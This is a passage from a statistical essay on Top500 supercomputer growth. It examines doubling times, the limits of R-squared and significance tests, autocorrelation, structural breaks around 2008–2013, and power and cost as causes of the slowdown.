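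LineShine's score on the HPCG benchmark is only 1 percent of its Rmax, but a low ratio does not by itself imply slower growth. If every machine's HPCG score were 1 percent of its Rmax, the HPCG line would be lower than the Rmax line but have the same slope.

The HPCG score and Rmax grow at different rates only if the score changes as a percentage of Rmax, and that percentage has varied a good deal. Sunway TaihuLight's HPCG score was 0.4 percent of its Rmax, based on the figures in Dongarra's report, and Fugaku's was 3.6 percent. From TaihuLight to LineShine, Rmax grew 24-fold and the HPCG score 59-fold. From Fugaku to LineShine, Rmax grew fivefold and the HPCG score only 1.4-fold. With so few machines, the choice of starting machine determines which measure seems to grow faster.

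Whether HPCG or Linpack scores grew faster between 2018 and 2022 depends on how many machines are counted. Benhari and colleagues found that the best HPCG score grew 5.5-fold and the best Linpack score 7.7-fold, but the combined score of the top five grew 6.1-fold on HPCG and 5.3-fold on Linpack. The HPCG list is also short, with 15 machines when it began in 2014 and 129 by late 2025, according to HPCG (2025).

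Performance on other workloads has grown at different rates. One test in the Graph500 ranking, breadth-first search, measures how many links per second a machine follows as it explores a huge network of linked points. The growth ratios in Benhari and colleagues imply that the best result on this test doubled every 45 months between 2014 and 2022, while the best Linpack result doubled every 19 months. Strohmaier and colleagues had expected a benchmark's details to have very little influence on the main trends, as long as it covered as wide a variety of machines as Linpack does. Graph500 had only 231 entries in 2023, so some of the difference may come from which machines took part.

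The speed of lower-precision arithmetic, which is common in AI, has grown faster than Linpack speed in at least one comparison. El Capitan is 4.1 times as fast as Fugaku on Linpack but 8.4 times as fast on HPL-MxP, the companion benchmark that allows lower precision.

### Machines missing from the list

Because entry is voluntary, the fastest machine on the list may not be the fastest in existence. This biases the doubling time only if the ratio between the two machines' speeds changes over time. Benhari and colleagues judge that the list was fairly complete at first but has become less so over the past ten years.

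Many of the missing machines belong to cloud and AI companies. ITPro quotes an estimate from TOP500 that five large American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, is the only cloud company's machine in the top ten. Tom's Hardware's *AMD supercomputers take gold and silver in latest Top500* noted in June 2025 that the list had no results for the machines that xAI and OpenAI use. As AI companies buy a growing share of new hardware, the absence of their machines makes the world's computing power appear to grow more slowly than it does.

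Linpack would not rank all of their machines fairly in any case. CHIE-4, owned by the Japanese company SoftBank, has 6 percent of LineShine's speed on Linpack but 42 percent on HPL-MxP.

Lower down, the list has had the opposite problem, because it has included machines that do little scientific computing. The Next Platform (2023) complained that pieces of large clusters at cloud and telecommunications companies dominated the middle third of the ranking. While such entries are arriving, they raise the performance needed to rank No. 500, and when they stop, that threshold grows more slowly. They don't affect the No. 1 series.

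China's participation has changed more than any other country's. In November 2019 it had 227 machines on the list, many of them from internet companies and of doubtful scientific use, according to The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm*. Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026) gives China 18 machines and the United States 163 by November 2026. TechSpot (2026) dates the withdrawal of China's most capable machines to 2023 and links it to worsening relations with the United States. In November 2025, insideHPC's *TOP500* reported that China was known to have several exaflop/s-class machines, none of them on the list.

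LineShine broke this pattern when it suddenly appeared on the list in 2026. According to media reports cited by the Ukrainian magazine Компьютерное Обозрение in *TOP500*, LineShine's builders had no state funding and so needed no extra approval to submit it. Other Chinese machines, some possibly faster, remain unlisted.

If LineShine's owners had decided not to submit it, El Capitan would still be first. The regression estimate of the doubling time for 2013–2026 would then rise from 22.5 to 22.8 months, and the endpoint estimate from 25.9 to 27.2 months. If instead the list had included a hypothetical machine twice as fast as LineShine in November 2026, the regression estimate would be 21.4 months and the endpoint estimate 22.2 months.

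## What R-squared and significance tests do and do not establish

Researchers usually support a fitted doubling time with two statistics. R-squared measures how closely the data follow the line, and a significance test checks whether the true slope could be zero. Domaille and colleagues used both to argue that the speeds and core counts of leading machines had grown exponentially and that growth had not begun to slow by 2013. But a series whose growth rate has nearly halved can still have a high R-squared and a highly significant slope, so these statistics are weak evidence that a single doubling time fits the whole period.

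### What R-squared measures

R-squared compares the fitted line with a flat one:

R² = 1 − SS_res / SS_tot

SS_res is the sum of the squared residuals. SS_tot is the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and a flat line at their average height. R-squared is 1 if every point lies on the fitted line and 0 if the fitted line fits the points no better than the flat line does.

For the imaginary computer centre whose growth slowed, SS_tot is 1.624 and SS_res is 0.0146, so R-squared is 0.991. The line accounts for 99 percent of the variation, even though the centre's growth rate fell from 100 to 57 percent a year.

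R-squared is so high here because it measures improvement over a flat line, which fits these data badly. For the No. 1 machines of November 1993 to November 2026, a flat line at the average logarithm of speed puts every machine at 1.3 petaflop/s. This is about 10,000 times too fast for 1993 and 1,700 times too slow for 2026. Any line that rises at roughly the right rate removes nearly all of this error, which brings R-squared close to 1.

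A line with a high R-squared can also miss individual machines by a wide margin. The Plymouth line for Rmax has an R-squared of 0.9796, so the residuals make up only 2 percent of the variation. But speed rose so much over those 20 years that this 2 percent corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.56 in the natural logarithm. A machine one standard deviation above the line was therefore 1.75 times as fast as the trend.

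### The test for a slope of zero

The usual significance test starts from the hypothesis that the true slope is zero and the points rise only by chance. It combines the number of points, n, with the correlation r between the date and the logarithm. For a rising line, r is the square root of R-squared. The test statistic is

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

If the hypothesis is true and the residuals are independent, t falls outside the range from about −2 to 2 in 5 percent of samples. Statisticians call a t outside this range significant at the 5 percent level.

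For the Plymouth core counts, r is 0.92. With 126 points, t is 0.919 × √124 / √0.155, or 26. With the students' own figure of 63 points, t is 18. Their threshold of about 0.25 for r is equivalent to this test, because an r of 0.25 with 63 points gives a t of roughly 2. With 126 points, the threshold is about 0.175. A correlation of 0.92 would be significant even with five points, for which the threshold is 0.88.

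The test therefore rejects the hypothesis that core counts had no linear trend, which nobody believed. The fitted line rises from about 320 cores in 1993 to almost 700,000 in 2013, and comparing any two lists a decade apart would have been enough to show the growth.

The No. 1 series passes the significance test especially easily because the record never falls. If the top speed had stayed the same from 1993 to 2024, doubled in 2025 and not changed in 2026, R-squared would be only 0.17, but t would be 2.5, and the trend would count as significant.

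Exponential growth is a much stronger claim than an upward trend, because it requires the percentage growth rate to stay constant. The t-test is only a test of whether the slope differs from zero, under the assumption that the logarithms follow a straight line. To test for a constant growth rate, an analyst has to compare the slopes in different parts of the period, which the Plymouth study did not do.

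### Why a slowdown can leave R-squared high

Domaille and colleagues wrote that if growth slowed seriously, a line fitted to the logarithms would have a low R-squared. Their values were high, so they saw no indication of a slowdown.

This argument fails even for perfect data. Suppose the logarithm of speed has no scatter at all, and rises with a slope of s + d in the first half of a period and s − d in the second. Here s is the mean slope and d is half the difference between the two slopes. If time t runs from −1 to 1 and the slope changes at zero, then, apart from a constant,

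ln y = st − d|t|

where |t| is the distance from the midpoint. The term d|t| has the same values on both sides of the midpoint, so it does not tilt the fitted line, whose slope is s. The line accounts for the variance of st and leaves the variance of d|t| in the residuals. The variance of t is 1/3, because t runs evenly from −1 to 1. The variance of |t|, which runs evenly from 0 to 1, is 1/12. This gives

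R² = (s²/3) / (s²/3 + d²/12)

If the slope halves, s + d is twice s − d, so s = 3d. The formula then becomes 3d² / (3d² + d²/12) = 36/37, or 0.973. The straight line still accounts for 97 percent of the variation, even though the doubling time has doubled.

| Slope in the second half, relative to the first | R-squared |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.000 |
| Half | 0.973 |
| A quarter | 0.917 |
| Zero | 0.800 |

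If growth stopped halfway through a noise-free log-linear series, R-squared would still be 0.8. The slope would have to fall by 92 percent at the midpoint to lower R-squared to 0.845, the value that Domaille and colleagues found for cores and called "reasonably strong". An acceleration lowers R-squared as much as a slowdown of the same size, because R-squared depends only on the square of the change in slope relative to the average slope.

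A slowdown near the end of the period is even harder to detect. If growth is perfectly steady for the first 90 percent of the period and then stops, R-squared is still 0.997. In the 20 years of the Plymouth data, this would mean no progress for the last two years.

Real data also have scatter, but a high R-squared still doesn't show that the growth rate was constant. If the Plymouth speeds had scattered just as much and their growth rate had halved midway, R-squared would have fallen from 0.98 to 0.95. Few readers would call 0.95 weak, or know that constant growth would have given 0.98.

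A line fitted to the No. 1 machines on all 34 November lists from 1993 to 2026 has a slope of 0.786 doublings a year, or a doubling time of 15.3 months. Its R-squared is 0.983, slightly higher than the Plymouth study's value for Rmax, even though the doubling time lengthened from 12.9 months before 2013 to 22.5 months afterwards.

The residuals show the problem. The last column of this table gives the machines' speed as a percentage of the fitted line, averaged on the logarithmic scale.

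| November lists | Above the line | Below the line | Average speed relative to the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–2001 | 0 | 9 | 58% |
| 2002–2018 | 16 | 1 | 177% |
| 2019–2026 | 1 | 7 | 54% |

The residuals form an arch, as they do in the calculation with two slopes. If growth had been steady, points above and below the line would be mixed throughout. Tianhe-2's speed in 2013 was 3.9 times the fitted value, while LineShine's in 2026 was about a fifth of the fitted 10.5 exaflop/s. Over the whole period, points typically differ from the line by a factor of two.

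### Autocorrelation and the number of independent points

Residuals are autocorrelated when neighbouring ones resemble each other. Ordinary error bars assume that residuals are independent, so that each additional point adds new information about the slope. If a machine is above the line mainly because its predecessor was, that machine's point adds much less.

The Top500 has an obvious source of autocorrelation, since the same machine often stays at the top. Only 22 machines have been No. 1 on the 68 lists, an average of about three lists each. According to TOP500's history of the list, ASCI Red and BlueGene/L each led seven in a row. Using both of each year's lists instead of only November's doubles the number of points but adds only four machines to the 18 that led in November. *Variable Trends in Economic Time Series* discusses the same difficulty in economics and notes that observations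 must differ enough from one another to be informative.

Fitting a straight line to a curved trend also produces autocorrelated residuals. In the No. 1 series, residuals in the middle of the period are nearly all positive because the real growth path bends. Between 1993 and 2026, the residuals change sign only 6 times, compared with the roughly 17 changes expected if the signs were random.

The Durbin–Watson statistic measures how much neighbouring residuals differ:

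DW = Σ(eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁)² / Σeᵢ²

Here eᵢ is the residual in year i. The statistic is about 2 if residuals are independent and close to 0 if each one is almost the same as the last, because the differences between them are then small. For the No. 1 series, the squared differences add up to 15.3 and the squared residuals to 35.1, so the statistic is 0.44. The correlation between neighbouring residuals is 0.71.

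Ignoring this correlation makes the doubling time look far more precise than it is. The ordinary standard error of the slope is 0.018, which gives a 95 percent interval of 0.749 to 0.823 doublings a year, or a doubling time of 14.6 to 16.0 months. A common correction assumes that each residual equals 71 percent of the previous one plus an independent random term. It multiplies the standard error by √(1.71/0.29), or about 2.4, and widens the interval to 13.7 to 17.2 months. Under that assumption, the 34 points carry about as much information as six independent ones.

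### When a random walk looks like a trend

The correction still assumes that deviations from the trend fade. In a random walk they never do, so a regression can look very convincing and still mean nothing.

Granger and Newbold (1974) investigated regressions between unrelated series in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, after seeing published equations with a very high R-squared and a very low Durbin–Watson statistic (0.99 and 0.093 in the most extreme case). They simulated 100 pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 steps long, and regressed one walk in each pair on the other. A test at the 5 percent level should have found a relationship in about 5 of the pairs, but it found one in about three quarters of them. The ordinary standard errors were too small by a factor of 5.6, so t had to be above 11.2, not 2, to count as evidence of a relationship.

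Adding more unrelated random walks made the results look even better. With five of them as explanatory variables, the test gave a significant result in 96 of 100 simulations, and R-squared averaged 0.59 after a correction for the number of variables. When Granger and Newbold used the change from each step to the next instead of the level, the test gave a significant result in only 2 to 10 of every 100 simulations.

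The problem also affects trend lines, even though their explanatory variable, the date, is not random. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, fitted lines to random walks with no trend. R-squared was about 0.44 however long the series was, and the standard tests were strongly biased towards finding a trend. A widely used correction for autocorrelation removed only part of the bias.

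The clear upward drift in the No. 1 series makes R-squared higher still. If the series were a random walk with drift, its expected SS_res would be (n² − 4)/15 times the variance of the yearly shocks. The yearly gains in the base-2 logarithm have a variance of 0.475, so the expected value for 34 points is 36.5. The actual value is 35.1. A random walk with the same average gain and variance would have an R-squared of about 0.98, almost exactly that of the real series. R-squared therefore cannot distinguish growth that returns to a fixed exponential path from a random walk with drift.

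Even the arch in the residuals is ambiguous by itself. Nelson and Kang (1981), in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series*, showed that fitting a line to a random walk leaves residuals that appear cyclical. The dominant cycle is 0.83 times as long as the data, or about 28 years for a 34-year series. The No. 1 machines were mostly above the line for 17 years, half of a 34-year cycle. A long run of residuals on one side of the line shows that they are not independent, but the cause could be a change in the growth rate or an accumulation of lasting shocks.

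### Three sets of error bars

For a random walk with drift, the error bars are calculated from the yearly gains. The No. 1 series has 33 of them, with an average of 0.730 doublings and a standard deviation of 0.689. The standard error of the average is 0.689 / √33, or 0.120, and the 95 percent interval runs from 0.485 to 0.974 doublings a year, which corresponds to a doubling time of 12.3 to 24.7 months.

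| Assumption about deviations from the trend | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent from year to year | 15.3 | 14.6–16.0 |
| Partly carried over, then fading | 15.3 | 13.7–17.2 |
| Permanent | 16.4 | 12.3–24.7 |

The central estimates are close, but the interval for permanent deviations is almost nine times as wide as the one for independent deviations. All three calculations also assume that the underlying growth rate stayed the same from 1993 to 2026, and the slowdown puts this in doubt. The intervals of 14.6–16.0 and 13.7–17.2 months describe the uncertainty of an average that may not apply to any part of the period, since they contain neither the earlier doubling time of 12.9 months nor the later one of 22.5.

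The average gain was 0.90 doublings a year up to 2013 and 0.46 afterwards. The random-walk interval contains both rates, but only because a run of small random shocks could account for the difference under the random-walk assumption.

The two approaches give very different results when used to test whether the growth rate was constant. With ordinary standard errors, the difference between the regression slopes for 1993–2013 and 2013–2026 has a t-statistic of about 12, far above the threshold of 2. Under a random-walk model, the difference between the average gains in the two periods has a t-statistic of 1.9, just below it.

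Fitting the two periods separately helps to decide between them:

| | 1993–2026 | 1993–2013 | 2013–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time (months) | 15.3 | 12.9 | 22.5 |
| Ordinary 95% interval (months) | 14.6–16.0 | 12.4–13.4 | 20.2–25.4 |
| R-squared | 0.983 | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| Durbin–Watson statistic | 0.44 | 1.95 | 2.02 |
| Typical miss | 102% | 39% | 31% |

Here a miss of 39 percent means that a machine is 1.39 times as fast as the line, or slower than it by the same factor. When each period has its own line, the Durbin–Watson statistic is close to 2, which means that the residuals of neighbouring years are no longer correlated. A random walk would typically give about 0.7 over 21 years and about 1 over 14 years. Most of the autocorrelation in the long fit therefore seems to come from fitting one line to two periods with different growth rates.

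The yearly gains are also evidence against a random walk. In a random walk, one year's gain does not help predict the next, but in the No. 1 series the correlation between successive gains is −0.33, which fits the pattern of a leap followed by a pause. The evidence favours a trend with a change in slope rather than a random walk, but 34 years of data from 18 machines are not enough to be sure.

The t-statistic of 12 is still too high, because an analyst picked the periods after seeing where the line bends. Splitting the series at its midpoint avoids that choice and gives doubling times of 13.1 months for 1993–2009 and 21.1 months for 2010–2026, with Durbin–Watson statistics of 2.0 and 1.6. The t-statistic for the difference in slopes is then 9.5.

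### What R-squared is still good for

R-squared is still useful for describing how much a series scatters relative to its total rise. It can also compare two series fairly if they cover the same period and grow at similar rates. Rmax and Rpeak in the Plymouth study meet both conditions. Their R-squared values of 0.9796 and 0.9812 imply that the theoretical speeds scattered about 6 percent less around their line than the measured speeds did.

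If growth rates or periods differ, the comparison breaks down. For a straight trend with slope b,

R² = b²V / (b²V + σ²)

where V is the variance of the dates and σ² is the variance of the residuals. A steeper slope or a longer period raises R-squared even if the scatter stays the same. The No. 1 series for 1993–2013 has an R-squared of 0.993. With the same scatter but half the slope, it would have 0.972, and with the same scatter and slope over only ten years, 0.974. Slower growth is also part of the reason that the Plymouth core counts scored lower than the speeds.

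The formula also explains why, in the table of separate fits, the line for 2013–2026 has a lower R-squared than the line for all 34 years, even though its typical miss is 31 percent rather than 102 percent. An analyst who chose between the two by R-squared would pick the line that describes current growth much worse.

A low R-squared does not mean that the growth rate is wrong, either. In *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time*, Koomey reports that the performance per watt of Top500 machines doubled every 2.1 years between 2009 and 2019, whether the researchers looked at the top machine, the top 10 percent or the whole list. R-squared fell a lot as they included more machines, because a larger group contains a wider mix of designs.

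Two series that both rise steadily will correlate strongly whether or not one causes the other, as with the Gordon Bell Prize winners and the No. 1 machines. A high R-squared between them therefore does not establish a cause, even though researchers often describe R-squared as the share of the variation in one thing that another "explains". In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) found that differences in computing power explained 88 percent of the variation in chess programs' ratings from 1957 to 2019. But computing power rose by 38 percent a year over this period and ratings rose by 37.6 points a year, so the two would correlate strongly anyway.

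Thompson and colleagues have better evidence than R-squared that more computing power improves chess programs. A faster computer lets a program look more moves ahead. The researchers found that a tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 rating points, close to the 200 that the builders of the chess computer Deep Blue had estimated when planning it. In a doubling-time fit, the explanatory variable is the date, which doesn't make computers faster, so an R-squared of 0.98 means only that time and the logarithm of speed rose together.

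### What to report with a doubling time

A plot of the residuals against time would have shown most of the problems in the 1993–2026 fit. The vertical axis of the usual Top500 chart covers a factor of about 18 million, so a miss by a factor of two takes up only 4 percent of its height. A residual plot removes the trend, so the same miss appears much larger and the arch is easy to see without a statistical test.

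Researchers can also report robust standard errors, which allow for correlation between neighbouring residuals. The correction that widened the interval from 14.6–16.0 to 13.7–17.2 months is a simple version. Such corrections are rough for a series this short, because the correlation has to be estimated from the same few residuals. They also leave the fitted line unchanged, so if the growth rate has shifted, the interval is still built around a doubling time that wrongly assumes constant growth.

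An analyst can address the shift directly by fitting a separate line to each part of the data and reporting every slope. The study Koomey describes did this, counting each machine only in the year it started operating. The speed of the most powerful machines doubled about every year from 2002 to 2009 and every 2.3 years from 2009 to 2019. A single line through all 17 years would have hidden this difference. But shorter periods contain fewer machines, so each slope is less certain, and one unusually fast machine can change it considerably.

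Granger and Newbold suggested fitting models to both the levels and the changes of a series and interpreting the results together. They cited a study of British consumer spending from 1947 to 1962 in which the corrected R-squared was 0.99 for levels but −0.03 for changes, because the apparent relationship came entirely from the shared trend. The equivalent for a doubling time is to report the regression slope alongside the average yearly gain. In the No. 1 series, these give doubling times of 15.3 and 16.4 months. Their agreement supports the rough size of the long-run average, but the much wider interval around 16.4 months shows how much the precision depends on assuming a fixed trend.

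Published doubling times increasingly come with intervals. In O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, for example, a chart of doubling times for AI investment, research and performance has 95 percent error bars. Such intervals should normally be lopsided, with more room above the estimate than below it. The regression gives a symmetrical interval for the slope, b ± h, and the limits for the doubling time are

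ln 2 / (b + h) and ln 2 / (b − h)

Doubling time is inversely proportional to the slope b, so subtracting h from b changes the doubling time more than adding h does. For the No. 1 machines of 2013–2026, the regression interval extends 2.3 months below the estimate of 22.5 months and 2.9 months above it. For the random walk over all 33 years, where h is about a third of b, the interval extends 4.1 months below the estimate and 8.3 months above it.

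The shortcut of multiplying the slope's standard error by ln 2 / b² gives a symmetrical interval for the doubling time. It works well when the uncertainty is about 5 percent, but not when it is this large. For the random walk, it gives 10.9 to 22.0 months instead of 12.3 to 24.7, which makes slow growth look less likely than it is.

With few data, the upper limit of the doubling time can be very large. If the No. 1 series since 2013 is a random walk with drift, its 13 yearly gains imply a doubling time of 25.9 months, with a 95 percent interval from 14.5 to 120 months. If the half-width h is as large as the slope b, the interval for the slope includes zero and the doubling time has no upper limit. An analyst can avoid this problem by reporting the interval for the growth rate instead, which for the No. 1 series is 7 to 77 percent a year.

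## Whether growth has followed one exponential or several

The speed of the No. 1 machine doubled every 12.9 months from 1993 to 2013 and every 22.5 months from 2013 to 2026. The high R-squared of a single line fitted to the whole period hides this slowdown. Other researchers have also found a slowdown, but they date it anywhere from 2008 to 2013, mostly because they studied different parts of the list.

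### The break at the bottom of the list

In June 2008, the No. 500 machine fell slightly short of the exponential curve that the bottom of the list had followed for 15 years, and the shortfall grew on later lists. In a talk covered by The Next Platform (2019), Strohmaier called this "a real clean break" between two periods of stable exponential growth.

Strohmaier and colleagues fitted separate curves to the data before and after 2008. The speed of the No. 500 system grew 1.91-fold a year until 2008 and 1.55-fold a year from then until 2015, so the doubling time lengthened from 12.9 to 19.0 months.

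To find out why, they looked at processor sockets, each of which holds one chip, however many cores the chip has. A machine's speed is its number of sockets multiplied by its speed per socket, so the growth factors of the two also multiply. They measured both quantities on machines new to each list, leaving out those with vector processors or accelerators, whose chips differ too much from ordinary ones.

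| Growth factor per year | Until 2008 | After 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Sockets per machine | 1.29 | 1.07 |
| Speed per socket | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Product of the two | 1.87 | 1.55 |
| Actual growth at No. 500 | 1.91 | 1.55 |

The products come within about 2 percent of the actual growth. Processors kept improving at the same rate, but buyers added them more slowly. The number of sockets in a new machine doubled every 33 months before 2008, but would take ten years to double at the later rate. On a logarithmic scale, the slower growth in sockets accounts for about nine tenths of the slowdown at No. 500.

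The calculation is less informative about the top of the list because its sample excluded systems with accelerators, including record-holders such as Roadrunner and Titan.

### Later dates for the larger machines

Strohmaier (2018), in *Highlights of the 51st TOP500 List*, marked two breaks in growth on the same chart. The speed of the No. 500 machine departed from its earlier trend in June 2008, and the combined speed of all 500 machines did so five years later, in June 2013.

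Benhari and colleagues also saw a clear break in the second half of 2013. A follow-up, *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2025), found that growth since then has still been exponential, with a doubling time of about two years. The earlier paper's figure for the average doubling time since the list began, 1.87 years, cannot be right. At that rate, the list's total speed would have grown about 11,000-fold between June 1993 and June 2018, but Strohmaier's chart shows that it grew about a million-fold, from 1.17 teraflop/s to 1.21 exaflop/s.

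The study that Koomey describes, which the chipmaker AMD commissioned, split the record earlier, at 2009. The Next Platform's *The Supercomputing Efficiency Curve Bends In The Right Direction* gives the doubling times as 0.97 years before the split and 2.34 years after it. A single line fitted to the whole period, extended to 2022 with an estimate for the planned Frontier machine, would have given 1.35 years.

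The split at 2009 is weak evidence of a break in that year. Koomey explains that the data on energy efficiency, the study's other subject, became reliable only around 2009. In the November No. 1 series, the top speed doubled every 11 months from 2009 to 2013 and every 34 months from 2013 to 2019, so a window from 2009 to 2019 combines two different growth rates.

A regression on the November No. 1 machines for the same ten years gives a doubling time of 19 months, against Koomey's 28. Different counting methods may explain much of the gap. The study assigned each machine to the year it started operating, and in a year without a new record-holder, the fastest new machine is slower than the No. 1.

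Strohmaier attributes the five years between the two breaks to the different buyers at the top and bottom of the list. Most machines near the bottom belong to companies, which are sensitive to price. When new machines offered smaller improvements than before, these companies delayed purchases or bought less. Government laboratories at the top have fairly stable budgets, so they could save for an extra year or two and buy a larger machine. By 2013, according to The Next Platform, even the laboratories could not always keep lengthening the time between purchases.

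If this is right, the top machines should have pulled away from the rest between 2008 and 2013. In *An Analysis of System Balance and Architectural Trends Based on Top500 Supercomputers*, Khan, Sim and colleagues (2021) found that the gap between the No. 1 and median machines was widest in June 2013, at almost 400-fold. By 2019 it had narrowed but was still more than 100-fold.

### Testing for a break

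None of these studies establishes a break just by fitting two lines, because two lines always fit at least as well as one. A Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow, measures whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

F = [(SS₁ − SS₂) / 2] / [SS₂ / (n − 4)]

SS₁ is the sum of squared residuals around a single line, SS₂ is the sum around two separate lines, and n is the number of points. The 2 is the number of extra parameters, a second slope and a second intercept. If the growth rate is constant and the residuals are independent, F exceeds 3.3 in 5 percent of samples of 34 points.

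The test is valid only if the analyst chooses the date without looking at the data. June 2008 meets this condition fairly well for the No. 1 series, because Strohmaier found it in the No. 500 series. Fitting separate lines to 1993–2007 and 2008–2026 reduces the sum of squares from 35.1 to 10.4, which gives an F of 36. This is strong evidence against a single exponential, but it does not show that the break came in 2008, because testing the wrong date can also give a high F if the growth rate changed a few years later. Splitting the series after 2013 instead reduces the sum of squares to 6.7 and raises F to 64.

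An analyst who doesn't know the date of a break can try every date and keep the highest F. The highest of many values is much more likely than a single value to exceed 3.3 by chance, so the threshold has to be higher. The econometrician Donald Andrews calculated thresholds for such searches in 1993, and the one for two parameters and a search over the middle 70 percent of the data is about 5.9. His figures are for data without a trend, so they are only a rough guide here, but the highest F in the No. 1 series is 69, far above any plausible threshold.

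This highest value comes from a split after November 2010, partly because separate lines don't have to meet. The second line starts about twice as high as the first ends, which accounts for the jump to the K computer in 2011. If the lines have to meet, the best date for the bend is August 2013, with a 95 percent interval from about the end of 2011 to the end of 2014. Moving the bend to June 2008 would almost double the sum of squared residuals. The No. 1 series therefore supports the date that both Strohmaier and Benhari and colleagues give for the whole list.

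All these results assume that machines scatter around a trend. If the series is a random walk with drift, the evidence for a break is weak. Among dates in the middle 70 percent of the series, a split at 2013 gives the highest t-statistic, 1.9. The usual threshold is 2, and Andrews's method raises it to about 3 to account for searching over many dates.

There may also be more than one break. The economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several dates. For each number of breaks, their method finds the dates that minimize the squared residuals, and it adds another break only if the fit improves enough. The No. 1 series jumped sharply when the Earth Simulator arrived in 2002, a possible second break, but splitting 1993–2013 there gives an F of only 3.3, below the threshold of 3.6 that would apply even if the date had been chosen in advance.

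### A sudden bend or a gradual curve

Growth could also have slowed little by little. The simplest way to describe this is to add a squared term to the line:

log₂ y = a + bt + ct²

If c is negative, the growth rate falls by the same amount every year. For the No. 1 machines of 1993–2026, the fitted curve's doubling time rises from 10.8 months in 1993 to 25.8 months in 2026.

This curve fits much better than a straight line, but less well than two lines that meet in November 2013. The sum of squared residuals is 11.2 for the curve and 6.9 for the two lines, even though both models have three parameters once the meeting date is fixed. Machines typically differ from the curve by 49 percent and from the two lines by 37 percent.

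The growth rates within each period also favour a sudden bend. If growth had slowed gradually, the doubling time should have lengthened throughout, but it was 15.2 months for 1993–2001 and 13.0 months for 2002–2013. After the break, it was 27.9 months for 2013–2019 and 28.8 months for 2020–2026. Both are longer than the 22.5 months for 2013–2026 as a whole because the jump from Summit to Fugaku falls between the two shorter periods.

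At the bottom of the list, growth has slowed more than once:

| Period | Doubling time at No. 500 (months) |
|---|---|
| 1993–2008 | 12.9 |
| 2008–2015 | 19.0 |
| June 2015–June 2018 | 17.0 |
| June 2018–November 2020 | 33 |
| November 2020–November 2026 | 65 |

The first two rows are the fits by Strohmaier and colleagues. The other rows use only the first and last values, so they are less reliable, but the later slowdown is too large to be a product of the method. The faster growth of 2015–2018 came while Chinese internet companies were adding many machines, which raised the speed needed to make the list. A single break in 2008 described this series well in 2015, but it no longer does. With so few periods, it is hard to tell whether the later slowdown was a second break or a gradual decline.

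### The end of Dennard scaling

Strohmaier attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, a rule for shrinking transistors without making the chip use more power. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) explains that a circuit's power is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), its clock frequency and the square of its voltage.

Suppose engineers make every part of a transistor smaller by a factor k. Its capacitance falls by k. Under Dennard scaling, they also lower the voltage by k and raise the clock frequency by k. The power per transistor changes by

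(1/k) × (1/k)² × k = 1/k²

The same area holds k² times as many transistors, so the chip's total power stays the same. With k = 1.4, each new generation has about twice as many transistors running 1.4 times as fast on the same power.

Clock frequency stopped rising steadily in the mid-2000s because transistors had become so small that current leaked through them and chips overheated. Manufacturers put more cores on each chip instead, but The Next Platform points out that most programs gain less from twice as many cores than from a clock twice as fast.

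The timing of slower progress in chips fits a break in 2008, but the socket data seem to conflict with the idea that it caused the slowdown. If it had, speed per socket should have grown more slowly, but Strohmaier and colleagues found that it kept growing 1.45-fold a year. In 2015 they attributed most of the slowdown to machine size.

Both findings can be true if the effect came through buyers' decisions. Linpack makes good use of extra cores, so speed per socket on the benchmark could keep growing while ordinary programs gained less. A company whose own programs ran only a little faster on new chips would have less reason to buy a large machine, which would appear in the data as slower growth in the number of sockets. This explanation is plausible, but nobody can test it with the Top500 alone, because the list doesn't record how much faster buyers' own programs ran.

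### Power and money

The end of Dennard scaling also made larger machines harder to power. A machine's speed is its power consumption multiplied by its efficiency in flop/s per watt. Once a laboratory reaches the limit of its electricity supply, its machines can get faster only as quickly as their efficiency improves. In *TOP500 Meanderings*, Feldman (2017) described the options at that point as building a larger facility, waiting for more efficient hardware or renting computing power from a cloud company.

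The growth in power consumption did slow sharply. The highest consumption of any machine on the list rose from about 2 megawatts in 2007 to 17.8 megawatts for Tianhe-2, according to Feldman, whose article misprints the unit as kilowatts. Tianhe-2 joined the list in 2013, so consumption doubled about every 23 months. LineShine uses 42.2 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware. Between Tianhe-2 and LineShine, the doubling time was more than ten years.

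LineShine is 65 times as fast as Tianhe-2 because it uses 2.4 times as much power and does 27 times as much work per watt. Rising power consumption contributed about 0.53 doublings a year before 2013 and has contributed about 0.10 since. That drop of 0.43 is close to the drop in the No. 1 series, whose growth rate fell from 0.93 to 0.53 doublings a year. The comparison is rough, since it depends on three machines and the one from 2007 was not the fastest of its time. Even so, it makes power the best-supported explanation for the slowdown in the No. 1 series.

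Growth after 2018 supports the same conclusion. Benhari and colleagues found that the leading machines' average power consumption stayed almost constant from 2014 to 2018, then doubled by 2022. The No. 1 machine's growth sped up at the same time.

Growth in energy efficiency may now be slowing as well. The most efficient machine on the list went from 4.5 gigaflop/s per watt in late 2013 to 65.4 in 2023, a doubling about every 31 months. In their follow-up, Benhari and colleagues found no significant improvement on the latest lists. If that continues, faster machines will have to use more power.

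Spending on leading machines has not fallen. The Next Platform's *Driving HPC Performance Up Is Easier Than Keeping The Spending Constant* compares their prices in 2023 dollars. The Cray 1A cost $36.8 million in 1977, ASCI Red $72 million in 1997 and Jaguar $215 million in 2008. The contract for Aurora, delivered in 2023, was worth $500 million, although Intel wrote off $300 million of that because of delays.

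Prices rose by about 0.14 doublings a year from ASCI Red to Jaguar, and by about 0.08 from Jaguar to Aurora, using Aurora's contract price. If these machines are typical, slower growth in budgets explains only a small part of the slowdown at the top of the list. Growth at No. 500 did not recover when the economy did, which is evidence against another early explanation, the recession that began in 2007.

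### Machines kept longer

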